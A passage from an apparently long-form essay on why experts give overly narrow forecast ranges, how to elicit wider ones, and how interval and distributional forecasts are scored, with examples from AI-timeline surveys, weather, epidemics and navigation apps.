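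Professional economic forecasters show the same pattern. Economists in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters regularly predict quantities such as growth and inflation. Campbell and Moore (2024), in *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, found that these economists reported 53% confidence in their forecasts on average but were right 23% of the time.

Expertise can be valuable even when experts' hit rate is poor. Yaniv and Foster point out that experts may make smaller errors than lay people and also give narrower ranges. If an expert's errors and ranges are both half the size of a beginner's, the two have the same hit rate, but the expert's answers are much more useful. A poor hit rate means that we can't take the stated 90% literally, but to judge how much the expert knows, we also need to look at the size of the errors.

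### The trade-off between accuracy and informativeness

One explanation for these results is that people aren't trying to state a probability. In an experiment by Yaniv and Foster, participants saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". They also learned that the correct answer was 159, which only the second range contains. When asked which estimate was better, 90% chose the first.

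Yaniv and Foster concluded that listeners want an estimate to be both accurate and informative, and will accept some error to get more information. They measure accuracy by the normalized error,

(t − m)/g

where t is the true value, m is the speaker's best guess (or the midpoint of the range) and g is the width of the range. The range contains the truth when the result is between −0.5 and 0.5. For "140 to 150" it is 14/10, or 1.4. For "50 to 300" it is about −0.06. The estimate "130 to 132" scores 14, far worse than "120 to 140" at about 1.5, although the midpoints are almost the same distance from the truth. Someone who claims more precision pays more for the same mistake.

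Widening a range reduces the normalized error but makes the range less informative. When Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, had people rank estimates in three studies, the rankings fitted a model that simply adds the two considerations together. A simple version of such a model, with the logarithm of the width standing for lost information, is

penalty = |t − m|/g + a ln g

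where a is how much the listener cares about information. The listener prefers the estimate with the lower penalty. In the United Nations example, "140 to 150" wins whenever a is above about 0.4.

By the same formula, a speaker who wants to please this listener and expects to be off by an amount e should give a range of width e/a, where the penalty is lowest. This width depends on how wrong the speaker expects to be and how much the listener values information, but not on the confidence level the experimenter asked for. If people choose ranges in roughly this way, that would help explain why asking for 95% instead of 50% changes so little.

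The formula also implies that people will give wider ranges on questions they know less about, and they do. In all three of Yaniv and Foster's groups, people gave wider ranges on the questions where their errors were larger, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. People in the group with a choice of scales could tell which questions were hard and adjusted for it, which kept their hit rate between 37% and 56% on every scale except the coarsest. If they had used the finest scale for every question, their hit rate would have been only 5%, and with the second-coarsest it would have been 67%.

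Yaniv and Foster therefore suggest reading an intuitive range as a prediction of how large the error will be. In the group that chose among scales, someone who named a decade was likely to be wrong by up to two decades, and very unlikely to be wrong by a century. If the same holds for forecasts, an expert who says "the 2030s" roughly means "2035, but I could easily be ten years out". It may not hold, because people have had their whole lives to learn roughly how well they remember historical dates, but few have had any practice at forecasting events decades away.

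Listeners can judge how informative a forecast is as soon as they hear it, but they can judge its accuracy only when the outcome is known. Yaniv and Foster think this delay may push forecasters towards narrow ranges. A forecast of next year's inflation rate can be checked in about a year, but a pundit who gives precise dates for events in the 2050s can build a reputation on them and retire before anyone can check them.

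Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) studied how people answer when they know too little to give a range that is both narrow enough to be informative and wide enough to be trusted. Participants could make their answers as wide as they liked, but they often chose an informative answer that they weren't confident in, especially when they knew little. Some avoided choosing between informativeness and confidence by answering "don't know" when they had that option.

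Many experts on long-range questions are probably in this position. A survey that requires everyone to give a date will include some people who would rather have declined. Their ranges may be narrow because a range wide enough to reflect their uncertainty felt like no answer.

### A defence of narrow ranges

Dorst and Mandelkern argue that this makes narrow ranges reasonable. On their view, people who are unsure of an answer usually guess, and a good guess balances its chance of being true against how many other answers it rules out. If three candidates in an election have chances of 45%, 35% and 20%, naming the favourite is a sensible reply to a friend who asks who will win, even though the favourite will probably lose.

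Their numbers for this example fit a formula in which the value of a guess is P × J^r. P is the probability that the guess is true, r is the fraction of possible answers it rules out, and J measures how much the speaker cares about being informative. Naming the favourite is worth 0.45 × J^(2/3) and naming the top two candidates is worth 0.80 × J^(1/3), so naming only the favourite is worth more if J is above about 6.

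The same calculation works for dates. Suppose an expert thinks an event will happen within a century and privately gives the ten successive decades chances of 30%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7%, 5%, 3%, 2%, 2% and 1%. If J is 4, the best guess is the first three decades, which are worth 0.70 × 4^0.7, or about 1.85. A 90% range must cover the first six decades and is worth only about 1.60. The expert will therefore say "within thirty years" and believe it 70% likely. If the interviewer asked for a 90% range, that answer counts as overprecise, even if the expert's private probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

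Dorst and Mandelkern simulated people with well-calibrated beliefs and a preference for informative guesses, with J measuring the strength of that preference. They became overprecise once J reached 3 or 4, which is lower than the J needed to name the favourite in the election.

They also think that widening everyday estimates enough to be right 90% of the time would make them useless. People asked when they will arrive for dinner would have to say "between 5 and 8" instead of "around 5:30". This seems right about dinner, but it matters less for a government deciding when to start a safety programme, because the unlikely dates may determine its choice.

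One reader of the essay objected that people are irrational if they can do a task well, would gain by doing it well and still don't. If participants understood what a 90% interval was and earned more money for being well calibrated, then giving narrow ranges would be a mistake, even if such ranges are useful in conversation. Another reader had a simple explanation for the mistake. People give ranges with about 50% confidence in daily life, and they give a similar range when a researcher asks for an unfamiliar 90% interval.

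Dorst largely agreed with the second reader. To the first, he replied that most of the experiments don't reward people for honest ranges, and that it is hard to see how they could. If researchers pay for every hit, people should give enormous ranges. If they pay for getting exactly nine ranges out of ten right, the best strategy is to give nine ranges from zero to infinity and one that is certain to miss. However, statisticians have a formula that penalises both width and misses in such a way that honest bounds score best, so the experiment is possible. Dorst accepted that if people stayed overprecise even with the right rewards, they would be making at least a local mistake. He compared it to the Stroop task, in which people asked to name the colour of a word's ink make mistakes because they can't help reading the word, a habit that serves them well elsewhere.

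The guessing theory explains part of the gap but probably not all of it. In a study that Dorst and Mandelkern cite, people's 80% intervals contained the true value 39% of the time when they gave a range directly. When they gave two separate bounds, a format in which a narrower answer is no more informative, the intervals contained it 57% of the time. The change of format closed 18 points of a 41-point gap. Teigen and Jørgensen's participants were also right less often than even the modest confidence they later reported would imply. So people seem to leave out some uncertainty they are aware of, and they are also overconfident.

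If experts know more about their own uncertainty than their ranges show, a better question can draw out that knowledge. It will help less if they are sincerely overconfident, in which case they need a record of how often they have been wrong.

### Ranges for AI progress

In *You should forecast the future of AI* (November 2024), the machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini posted about 30 questions for his readers on what AI would be able to do in 2027 and 2030. For half the questions, readers were to give the probability that something would happen. For the other half, they were to give a low and a high number that they were 90% sure the answer would fall between. Carlini offered to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to remind them what they had said.

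In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) reported a problem with readers' ranges that was visible before the answers were due in 2027. One question asked what percentage of the other participants in a well-known programming contest the best available AI system would beat. Anyone unsure could have answered "0 to 100", but readers gave narrow ranges in different places, so at most half of the ranges could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be.

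This method can detect overprecision before the outcome is known, but only for the group. Some readers may be perfectly calibrated, and we can't yet tell which. A single question also can't show that the group is overconfident, because even good forecasters sometimes all miss together. But Carlini says the overconfidence was consistent across all the questions. If the ceiling is about as low on the others, the group's overall hit rate must be far below 90%.

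In February 2025 Carlini said it was too early to grade the answers. The questions concern 2027 and 2030, so the full hit rate won't be known for some time. The participants were readers of his website who chose to take part, so they may differ from AI experts in general.

Another survey can already be checked, though only for its median forecasts. At the start of 2025, 421 people made forecasts about AI for the end of that year. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts were close on several benchmarks. But the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Even for this one-year forecast, someone whose best guess matched the median would have needed an upper bound almost twice as high to include the outcome. A good record on medians is weak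 evidence that people's ranges are wide enough for surprises like this.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports a result that points the other way. It reviews a 2016 survey in which 352 AI experts predicted when AI would reach various milestones. When the article was written, their 90% ranges had missed only once. They had expected AI to beat humans at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it had not. This is much better than students do on general knowledge questions. However, a date range can't turn out to be too early until its upper bound has passed, so many of the ranges had not yet been fully tested. If the ranges came from pooling the experts' answers, they would also be wider than most individual experts' ranges.

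### Better ways to ask

Since warnings have little effect, researchers have tried changing the question, most simply by asking for each bound separately. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2020) describes an experiment in which Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found that people were more overconfident when they gave one 80% range than when they gave a lower bound and an upper bound separately, each with 90% confidence. In principle the two requests are the same, since each bound leaves out 10%.

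Soll and Klayman suggested that people come up with more evidence when they have to think about each bound in turn. Asking "How early could this happen?" and then "How late could it happen?" means imagining two different futures. Dorst and Mandelkern think separate questions work because they remove the reward for giving a narrow range. As a range for Britain's population, "60 to 80 million" is more informative than "50 to 100 million", but as a lower bound, "60 million" is no more informative than "50 million". Both explanations could be right, and both suggest asking experts for their early and late dates separately.

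Teigen and Jørgensen also got wider ranges by asking people what they would exclude. The interviewer asks for improbably high and low values instead of two values that the truth probably lies between. For a forecast of a date, the questions could be "What date would be surprisingly early?" and "What date would be surprisingly late?"

A more thorough method is to take the choice of width away from the forecaster. The interviewer divides all possible outcomes into bins, the forecaster gives each bin a probability so that they total 100%, and the interviewer works out the range from these probabilities. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A Simple Remedy for Overprecision in Judgment*, found in three experiments that this significantly reduced overprecision. People who had used the bins first were also better calibrated when they later gave ordinary 90% intervals.

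Suppose an expert's first answer, when asked for an 80% interval, is "2030 to 2045". The interviewer offers six bins, and the expert fills them in like this:

| Period | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 12% |
| 2030 to 2034 | 23% |
| 2035 to 2044 | 27% |
| 2045 to 2064 | 18% |
| 2065 to 2099 | 10% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 10% |

The expert gave the period from 2030 to 2044 only a 50% chance. The bins imply an 80% interval from shortly before 2030 to 2100. The expert may have had these doubts from the start but had no reason to think about the 2070s until they had to assign a probability to each bin.

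People tend to spread their probability over whatever bins they see, so an interviewer who splits the distant future into five bins will probably get more probability there than one who uses a single bin. The interviewer can check for this by giving different people different bins. Using bins also doesn't eliminate overconfidence. Campbell and Moore found that economists were badly overconfident in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which asks for probabilities in preset bins.

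If an expert has already given a range and it can't be redone, it is still worth asking the expert how likely the range is to contain the true value. The answer may be well below the confidence level originally requested. It is probably still too high, but it is closer to what the expert believes than the requested level.

### When an expert gives an unusually wide range

Yaniv and Foster found that people tended to give wider ranges when their errors were larger. So when one person answers many questions in the same way, it is reasonable to take a wide range as a sign of ignorance. An expert who gives a five-year range for one technology and a fifty-year range for another very likely knows less about the second.

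Comparing two experts is harder, because the widths of their ranges also depend on how each expert handles the trade-off. Suppose two experts have the same lognormal distribution for a waiting time. The first gives "5 to 20 years" as a 90% interval, but it is really the 50% interval of that distribution. The second has read the research on overprecision and works out the true 90% interval, about 2 to 54 years. The second expert sounds much less informed, although both know the same things.

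An unusually wide range may come from someone who has noticed how often narrow ranges fail and has corrected for it. It may also come from someone who has barely thought about the question, or who wants to avoid ever being wrong. The width alone doesn't show which, so it helps to ask the expert what would have to happen for the event to come at the early end and what could delay it to the late end. Someone who has widened a range for good reasons should have something to say about both.

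## How ranges are scored

An expert may give an unusually wide range because they are uncertain or because they want to avoid ever being wrong. The surest way to tell which is to compare many of that expert's ranges with what happened. The usual measure is the hit rate, or coverage, which is the share of those ranges that contained the outcome.

Hit rate is a bad score on its own, because people can match the target hit rate without knowing anything. Anybody can hit exactly 90% with Dorst's trick of giving nine ranges from zero to infinity and one that is certain to miss.

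### Sharpness subject to calibration

Nine of those ten ranges have no sharpness. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, regardless of the outcome, and the simplest measure of it for ranges is their average width. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) proposed that forecasters should make their forecasts as sharp as they can while staying calibrated.

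They illustrated the need for this with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. In each round, the computer drew a number from a bell curve to represent the current state of the atmosphere, then drew the outcome from a second bell curve centred on that number. An ideal forecaster knew the current state and used it. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and gave the long-run distribution of outcomes every time. A third forecaster, named after the meteorologist Tom Hamill, assigned each forecast at random to one of three students. One student always aimed too high, another too low, and the third was always too unsure.

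| Forecaster | Hit rate of 50% ranges | Hit rate of 90% ranges | Average width of 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 3.62 |

All three have equally good hit rates, even though one ignored current conditions and another had no competent forecasters. Their ranges differ in width, and the climatological forecaster's are 41% wider than they need to be. The equivalent for dates would be someone who answers every question about a new technology with the historical spread of waiting times for new technologies. If that record were a fair guide, this person would be well calibrated, but could never tell you that one technology was closer than another.

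Hit rate and average width together can still mislead. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, simulated a quantity that is much harder to predict at some times than at others, and compared three recipes for 95% ranges over 100,000 forecasts. The recipe with the narrowest ranges had an average width of 3.79 and a hit rate of 94.98%, which looks better than the 4.00 and 95.01% of the recipe that reported the actual uncertainty each time. In a subtler version of Dorst's trick, the narrowest recipe shrank its range to a single point whenever the uncertainty was greatest, which reduced its average width but removed the warning when a user most needed it.

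With real forecasts, too, one method often has the better hit rate and another the narrower ranges. Gneiting (2004), in *Assessing Probabilistic Forecasts of Continuous Weather Variables*, compared two ways of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. In July 2003, the standard method's 90% ranges contained the actual wind speed 89.2% of the time and were 6.21 metres per second wide on average. A newer method's ranges contained it only 86.7% of the time but were 17% narrower. To say which method was better, we need a single score that gives sensible weights to width and misses.

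### The interval score

The most common one is the interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler published in 1972. Write the stated confidence as 1 − α, so that α is 0.2 for an 80% range. If the range runs from l to u and the outcome is y, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which y falls outside the range)

A range's score is its width, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For each year between the outcome and the nearest end of the range, the penalty is 10 points for an 80% range, 20 for a 90% range and 100 for a 98% range. Lower scores are better. By this measure, the newer wind forecasts were about 20% better than the standard ones in July, even though their ranges contained the outcome less often.

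The interval score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Suppose you are choosing the upper bound of an 80% range. Moving it one year later widens the range by a year, which always adds 1 penalty point. If the event comes after the new bound, the move also reduces your miss by a year, which removes 10 penalty points. Moving the bound later therefore improves your expected score as long as you think the event has more than a 10% chance of coming after it, and the best bound is where that chance is exactly 10%. The same argument applies to the lower bound, so your best range leaves out 10% on each side, as an 80% interval should.

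The penalty has to depend on how far the range misses. A simpler score would add a fixed penalty, say 20 points, to the width whenever the range misses. Someone whose honest 80% interval is 1 to 25 years would expect to score 28 (a width of 24, plus a 20% chance of the penalty). The same person could get a better score, 20, by naming a single moment and accepting the penalty. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, call this Casella's paradox, after the statistician George Casella. Raising the penalty to 40 would fix the problem for this question, but any fixed penalty would still reward naming a single moment when the honest range is wide enough, as it is on the questions people know least about.

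Two 80% ranges for the same event might be 1 to 25 years (roughly Kokotajlo's) and 3 to 5 years (Ord's guess at what people hear when someone says "four years").

| The event comes after | Score of "1 to 25 years" | Score of "3 to 5 years" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 24 | 2 |
| 10 years | 24 | 52 |
| 30 years | 74 | 252 |

The wide range scores better only if the event comes after 7.2 years. Suppose the waiting time is lognormal with an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years, exactly matching the wide range. The event then comes after 7.2 years only 39% of the time, so the overconfident forecaster beats the honest one about three times in five. The honest forecaster still does better on average, with an expected score of about 53 against 80, because the narrow range scores much worse when the event comes late. So anyone who judges the two forecasters by a single outcome will probably pick the wrong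 one.

A forecaster also needs to know which 80% range the interviewer wants. For a lopsided distribution like this one, the shortest range with an 80% chance of containing the date runs from about one month to 14 years. This is far narrower than 1 to 25 years, but nearly all of the remaining 20% falls on the late side. Its expected interval score is about 58, worse than the wider range's 53, because the formula rewards leaving out 10% at each end. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020) proved in *Scoring Interval Forecasts* that, for most realistic collections of distributions, no formula rewards the shortest range. An interviewer who plans to score the answers therefore has another reason to ask for the two bounds separately, each leaving out 10%.

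### Years or log years

A forecaster who said 3 to 5 years would score 22 if the event came after one year, narrowly beating the one who said 1 to 25, even though the wider range contained the date. The narrow range wins however early the event comes, because it can miss by at most three years on the early side, though there is no limit to how far it can miss on the late side.

One way round this is to take logarithms of the waiting times before scoring, so that a miss counts by its ratio to the bound instead of by the number of years. Using natural logarithms, the scores become:

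| The event comes after | Score of "1 to 25 years" | Score of "3 to 5 years" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.2 | 11.5 |
| 4 years | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 years | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| 30 years | 5.0 | 18.4 |

The wide range now scores better if the event comes before 2.3 years or after 6.6 years. A narrow range that misses the date by a factor of three now gets the same penalty whether the miss is on the early or late side.

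Brehmer and Gneiting show that the interval score remains proper on any scale that keeps dates in the same order. An expert's honest bounds are the same on the ordinary and logarithmic scales, so nobody has a reason to change an answer when the scorer uses logarithms. But people make mistakes, and the scale determines which mistakes are penalized most. Brehmer and Gneiting also show that the ordinary scale is essentially the only one on which the comparison stays the same when you add ten years to every date, and on which being too early and too late by the same amount are penalized equally. Those requirements are sensible for temperatures but less so for waiting times, because a five-year error means something very different when the wait is one year than when it is sixty.

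The scale matters even more when a scorer averages over many questions. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020), by Bracher, Ray and colleagues, warns that forecasts further ahead tend to have more variable scores and can dominate the average. One question with an 80% interval a century wide could outweigh someone's record on twenty short-range questions. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, which argues for transforming forecasts and outcomes before scoring them, similarly notes that scores based on absolute errors give most weight to large places and to the peak of the outbreak, and very little to whether a forecaster noticed an upswing while numbers were still low.

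I think logarithms are the better choice for most long-range dates. But a logarithmic score, like the width ratio, becomes very sensitive when the event may be only weeks away. A scorer can limit this by treating anything sooner than, say, three months as three months. The scorer should choose the scale before the outcomes are known, since otherwise it is easy to pick the one on which a favourite forecaster wins.

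### Scoring a whole distribution

Askanazi and colleagues looked at many ways of comparing ranges and found that all of them are flawed when the scorer doesn't know which percentiles the forecasters had in mind. They suggest asking for full distributions instead. The two most common scores for a distribution are the log score and the continuous ranked probability score.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and zero is perfect. Kokotajlo gives 35% to the presidential term that runs from January 2029 to January 2033. If the expert-level system arrives in that term, his score is log₂ 0.35, or about −1.5 bits. The sceptic from the earlier example, who gave 5% to each of the next three terms and 85% to everything later, would score −4.3. If the system arrives after January 2037, Kokotajlo scores −2.1 and the sceptic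 −0.2. The baseline greatly affected how informative each forecast looked, but it cancels out when we compare two forecasters on the same outcome.

The log score is proper, but someone who gives a period no probability at all scores minus infinity if the event happens then, and no later success can make up for it. The organisers of FluSight, a US flu forecasting competition, dealt with this by replacing any score below −10 with −10. For some years they also gave forecasters credit for probability placed on categories close to the right one. According to Bracher and colleagues, both changes made the score improper.

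An improper score can seem reasonable yet reward forecasters for hiding almost all of their uncertainty. Gneiting and Raftery showed this with 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model, and the runs usually agreed too closely. The typical error was about one and a half times their spread. Gneiting and Raftery then looked for the number by which to multiply the spread to get the best score. It was 2.41 for the log score and 1.62 for the continuous ranked probability score. They also tried an improper score, the probability a forecast gave to values within one millibar of the actual pressure. For that score the best multiplier was 0.02, which amounts to claiming near-certainty.

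Another objection to the log score is that it takes no account of distance. If the system arrives in 2034, a forecaster who put most of her probability on 2033 gets no more credit for it than one who put it on 2090. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does give credit for being close. For every possible date t, take the forecaster's probability F(t) that the event will have happened by then, and compare it with the truth, which is 0 for dates before the event and 1 from then on. Square each difference and add them up over all dates:

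CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − [1 if the event has happened by t, otherwise 0])² dt

The score is in years, and lower is better. If a forecaster names one date and claims to be certain of it, every difference is either 0 or 1, so the score is the number of years by which that date was wrong. The table compares a forecaster who is certain of "four years" with one who gives the lognormal distribution with an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years.

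| The event comes after | CRPS of "four years", for certain | CRPS of the lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0 | 1.9 |
| 10 years | 6 | 3.0 |
| 30 years | 26 | 17.0 |

Taking distance into account can change which forecast scores better. Bracher and colleagues imagine two forecasts of a count, such as the number of hospital beds needed on a certain day. One centres on 60 and is fairly spread out, and the other centres on 80 and is more concentrated. The actual number is 190. The first forecast gets a slightly better log score (−9.37 against −9.69), because its wider spread makes 190 a little less improbable. The second does better on a close relative of the CRPS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better), because most of its probability is nearer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the worst 5% of cases would have had 118 beds with the first forecast and 128 with the second, so the second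 would have served patients better. But the harsher log score may be the right choice if one confident mistake could be catastrophic.

The weighted interval score, a relative of the CRPS, averages the interval scores of several ranges and the error of the median. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of cases and deaths in the United States, asked each team for a median and eleven ranges, with confidence levels from 10% to 98%. With that many ranges, the weighted score comes very close to the CRPS. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* used it to score people's own forecasts. The score also splits into three penalties: one for width, one for aiming too high and one for aiming too low. For forecasts of dates, this split would show whether an expert's ranges are usually too wide or usually too early, which call for different advice.

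### "Not yet" and "never"

All these formulas need an outcome, and most long-range forecasts don't have one yet. But the fact that an event hasn't happened yet is also evidence. Once 7.2 years have passed without the event, the range of 1 to 25 years is certain to score better than the range of 3 to 5 on the ordinary scale, even though nobody can calculate either final score yet.

For full distributions, the scorer can treat "not yet" as an outcome. If the expert-level system doesn't exist in January 2037, Kokotajlo's log score is log₂ 0.24, or −2.1 bits, because he gave a 24% probability to its arriving later. The CRPS can also be used before the event happens. It adds up a separate score for each date, so the scorer can include only the dates that have passed, for which we know whether the event had happened by then. Gneiting and Raftery show that the CRPS is still proper when different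 dates get different weights, and leaving out future dates is the same as giving them a weight of zero.

A simplified example uses only three dates, the ends of the current presidential term and the next two. Kokotajlo's probabilities of arrival by then are 28%, 63% and 76%, and the sceptic's are 5%, 10% and 15%. If the system hasn't arrived by January 2029, Kokotajlo's score is 0.28², or 0.08, and the sceptic's is close to zero. If it still hasn't arrived by January 2037, the totals are 1.05 and 0.04. But if it arrives between 2029 and 2033, they are 0.27 and 1.54. The score in January 2029 shouldn't count for much, because Kokotajlo could be slightly behind then and still turn out to be much the better forecaster.

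If a forecaster gives a 15% chance that the event will never happen, their 80% interval has no upper end, so the interval score is infinite. The CRPS is infinite too. The forecaster's probability that the event has happened by any given year is at most 85%, so if the event does happen, every later year adds at least 0.15² to the score, and the total grows without limit.

The simplest remedy is a closing date. The scorer announces in advance that anything later than 100 years, including "never", will count as 100 years. The forecaster who gives "never" a 15% chance can then give 100 years as an upper bound. The score remains proper, because the rule treats all late outcomes alike without changing the order of the others. The score no longer separates people who expect the event in 150 years from people who think it impossible, but no scorer alive today could check which of them was right.

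### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke objects that the interval score and the CRPS combine accuracy and sharpness in one number. His simplest example, in *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy* (Cooke, 2022), is a forecaster who gives each of 100 coin tosses a 50% chance of heads. Any familiar proper score gives this forecaster the same total whether the coin comes up heads 50 times or 100 times, even though 100 heads in a row would convince any sensible person that the probabilities had been wrong.

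His other example uses a quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. One expert is certain that it lies between 0 and 0.7, and so wrongly rules out 30% of the outcomes. Another is certain that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and rules out 60%. Both can expect a CRPS of about 0.197, because the second expert's extra sharpness makes up for the extra overconfidence. The CRPS therefore can't always distinguish a somewhat overconfident expert from a badly overconfident one. The example doesn't show that the score encourages dishonesty, since an expert who gave the whole range from 0 to 1 could expect 0.167, which is better than either.

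Cooke's method, the classical model, scores the two qualities separately and combines them only at the last step. He described it in a 1991 book, and risk analysts have since used it in dozens of studies on subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanoes. Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers about ten "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, the expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

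The score for statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, fit those percentages at least as poorly. Suppose that on ten questions the true answers fall into one expert's four bins 1, 4, 4 and 1 times. These counts are close to those expected, and the score is about 0.83. Another expert's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so only four of the ten 90% ranges contain the answer, and the score is about 0.002.

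The information score uses relative entropy to measure how much more concentrated an expert's distributions are than a background distribution. The analyst spreads the background evenly, on either an ordinary or a logarithmic scale, over a range slightly wider than needed to cover all the experts' answers and the true value. The analyst then multiplies each expert's information score by their accuracy score and combines the experts' distributions, weighting each expert by the product. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a chosen cutoff get no weight.

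In practice, accuracy affects the product much more than informativeness does. In the example, the first expert's accuracy score is about 460 times the second's. If the second expert were three times as informative, the first would still get about 150 times as much weight. Cooke intended this so that experts couldn't make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

The main test is whether the weighted pool does better than one that weights every expert equally. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke compared the two in 33 studies. When they used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result, performance weights did better in all but one study. The decision analyst Robert Clemen had already objected that this comparison is unfair, because weights chosen to fit certain answers will do well on those answers. When he held some questions back for testing, he found no reliable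 advantage. Colson and Cooke also set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, and performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. They did better because their distributions were much more informative, although the equally weighted pools were statistically more accurate.

The case for performance weights is decent, but it depends on accepting some loss of calibration for a large gain in sharpness. That is an odd defence of a method designed to put calibration first. The weights are also sensitive to the number of seed questions. If both experts in the example answered twenty questions in the same proportions as before, the first expert's accuracy score would be about 450,000 times the second's, although neither had become better or worse.

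A bigger problem for long-range forecasts is finding suitable seed questions. An expert on volcanoes can answer questions about past eruptions, but someone forecasting an event decades away can be tested only on history or on the next year or two. Nobody knows how well skill on those questions carries over to long-range forecasts.

### How many forecasts it takes

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can score badly by chance. If they give 20 ranges at 80% confidence, 16 will contain the outcome on average, but about 3% of the time only 12 or fewer will. So a forecaster with 12 hits out of 20 is probably overconfident, but may just have been unlucky.

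Such a test also misses many overconfident people. Someone whose 80% ranges hit only 60% of the time still has about a 42% chance of passing by getting 13 or more hits out of 20. Smaller errors are harder to detect, and we would need about 110 ranges to have a good chance of telling a true hit rate of 70% from one of 80%.

These figures assume that the hits are independent, which is seldom true when one person makes all the forecasts about one field. Ranges for twenty AI milestones, for example, all depend on how fast the whole field moves. If progress is much faster than the forecaster expected, most of the ranges will miss for that one reason. In that case, the twenty ranges may provide little more evidence than two or three would.

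Comparing two forecasters on the same questions can be easier than judging one forecaster's calibration, because a surprise that hurts both scores partly cancels out. In the wind forecasts, the newer method had the better interval score in all seven months from May to November. If the two methods had been equally good and the months independent, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. But each month contained hundreds of forecasts, and all the outcomes were known within two hours.

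A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive gives us one range and, eventually, one outcome. Suppose we think an expert is equally likely to be well calibrated, with 80% ranges that contain the outcome 80% of the time, or badly overconfident, with 80% ranges that contain it only 40% of the time. If the event falls inside the range, the chance that the expert is well calibrated rises from 50% to 67%. If it falls outside, the chance drops to 25%. Either way, we would still be far from sure, and we might have waited 25 years. To judge the expert's calibration sooner, we have to look at other forecasts whose outcomes we already know.

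## Travel times and project completion dates as yardsticks

Drives and projects help show how wide an honest range should be, because people forecast them constantly and learn the outcome within minutes, months or a few years. For an ordinary drive, the upper end of an 80% range is about twice the lower end. For projects, it is roughly two to five times the lower end, although the people running them usually give much narrower ranges. These ratios provide a baseline for judging Kokotajlo's 80% interval, which has a width ratio of 25.

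### How a phone predicts an arrival time

A navigation app predicts your arrival mostly from how long other drivers took. Google Maps divides roads into pieces that average 50 to 100 metres and joins about twenty of them into a stretch that drivers often follow, according to *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion et al., 2021). For each stretch, it predicts the driving time for someone who enters it now, or in 10, 20, 30 or 60 minutes. To predict a whole trip, it adds up the times for the stretches along the route, using the prediction for when you are expected to reach each one.

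The predictions combine live speeds from roughly the last half hour with average speeds at the same time of the week over the past 17 weeks. The engineers also tested each source alone. The table gives the root-mean-square error, in seconds, for a single stretch of road in New York. This kind of average gives extra weight to large misses.

| Prediction based on | Entering now | Entering in an hour |
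|---|---|---|
| Live speeds alone | 42 | 70 |
| Past weeks alone | 48 | 52 |
| Full model | 37 | 47 |

Live traffic predicts the next few minutes better than the average of past weeks does, but it is worse at predicting conditions an hour ahead. For whole trips in New York in January 2021, the full model's error was 119 seconds, compared with 155 seconds for a forecast based only on past weeks. Part of that difference may be due to backup models that filled in missing data only for the full model.

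In Beijing, predictions from history alone do much worse. *DuETA* (2022) tested the system behind the Chinese service Baidu Maps on about 4.15 million routes from one week in November 2021. The system's average error was 178 seconds, or 21% of the trip time. Adding up the usual time for each piece of road at that time of day gave an average error of 367 seconds, or 41%. If the system's percentage errors roughly followed a bell curve, an 80% range would run from about a third below the prediction to a third above it, a width ratio of about 2.

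The errors probably don't follow a bell curve, because large ones are too common. For taxis in Manhattan, *Vehicle Rebalancing Under Adherence Uncertainty* (2024) reports a median error of about 2 minutes and a 99th percentile of about 11 minutes. On a bell curve with the same median, the 99th percentile would be less than 8 minutes.

Google has said that its predictions are accurate for over 97% of trips, but not how close a prediction must be to count as accurate. A hit rate is not very informative without the width of the ranges it applies to.

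*Scaling Real-Time Traffic Forecasting with a Graph-Aware Transformer* (Cirit, Luthra and Agrawal, 2026) describes a new system at the ride-hailing company Uber that explains about 30% of the variation in driving times on single pieces of road and about 85% for whole trips. Some of that 85% probably just reflects the fact that long trips take longer than short ones. The new forecasts contained more information than the old ones, but the arrival times shown to riders became less accurate when engineers fed the new forecasts into the model that produces them. The forecasts had drifted out of calibration between weekly updates, running too high or too low by amounts that varied with the city and the hour. The engineers fixed this by continually comparing recent forecasts with completed drives and correcting the difference, which they could do because Uber's forecasts can be checked within minutes.

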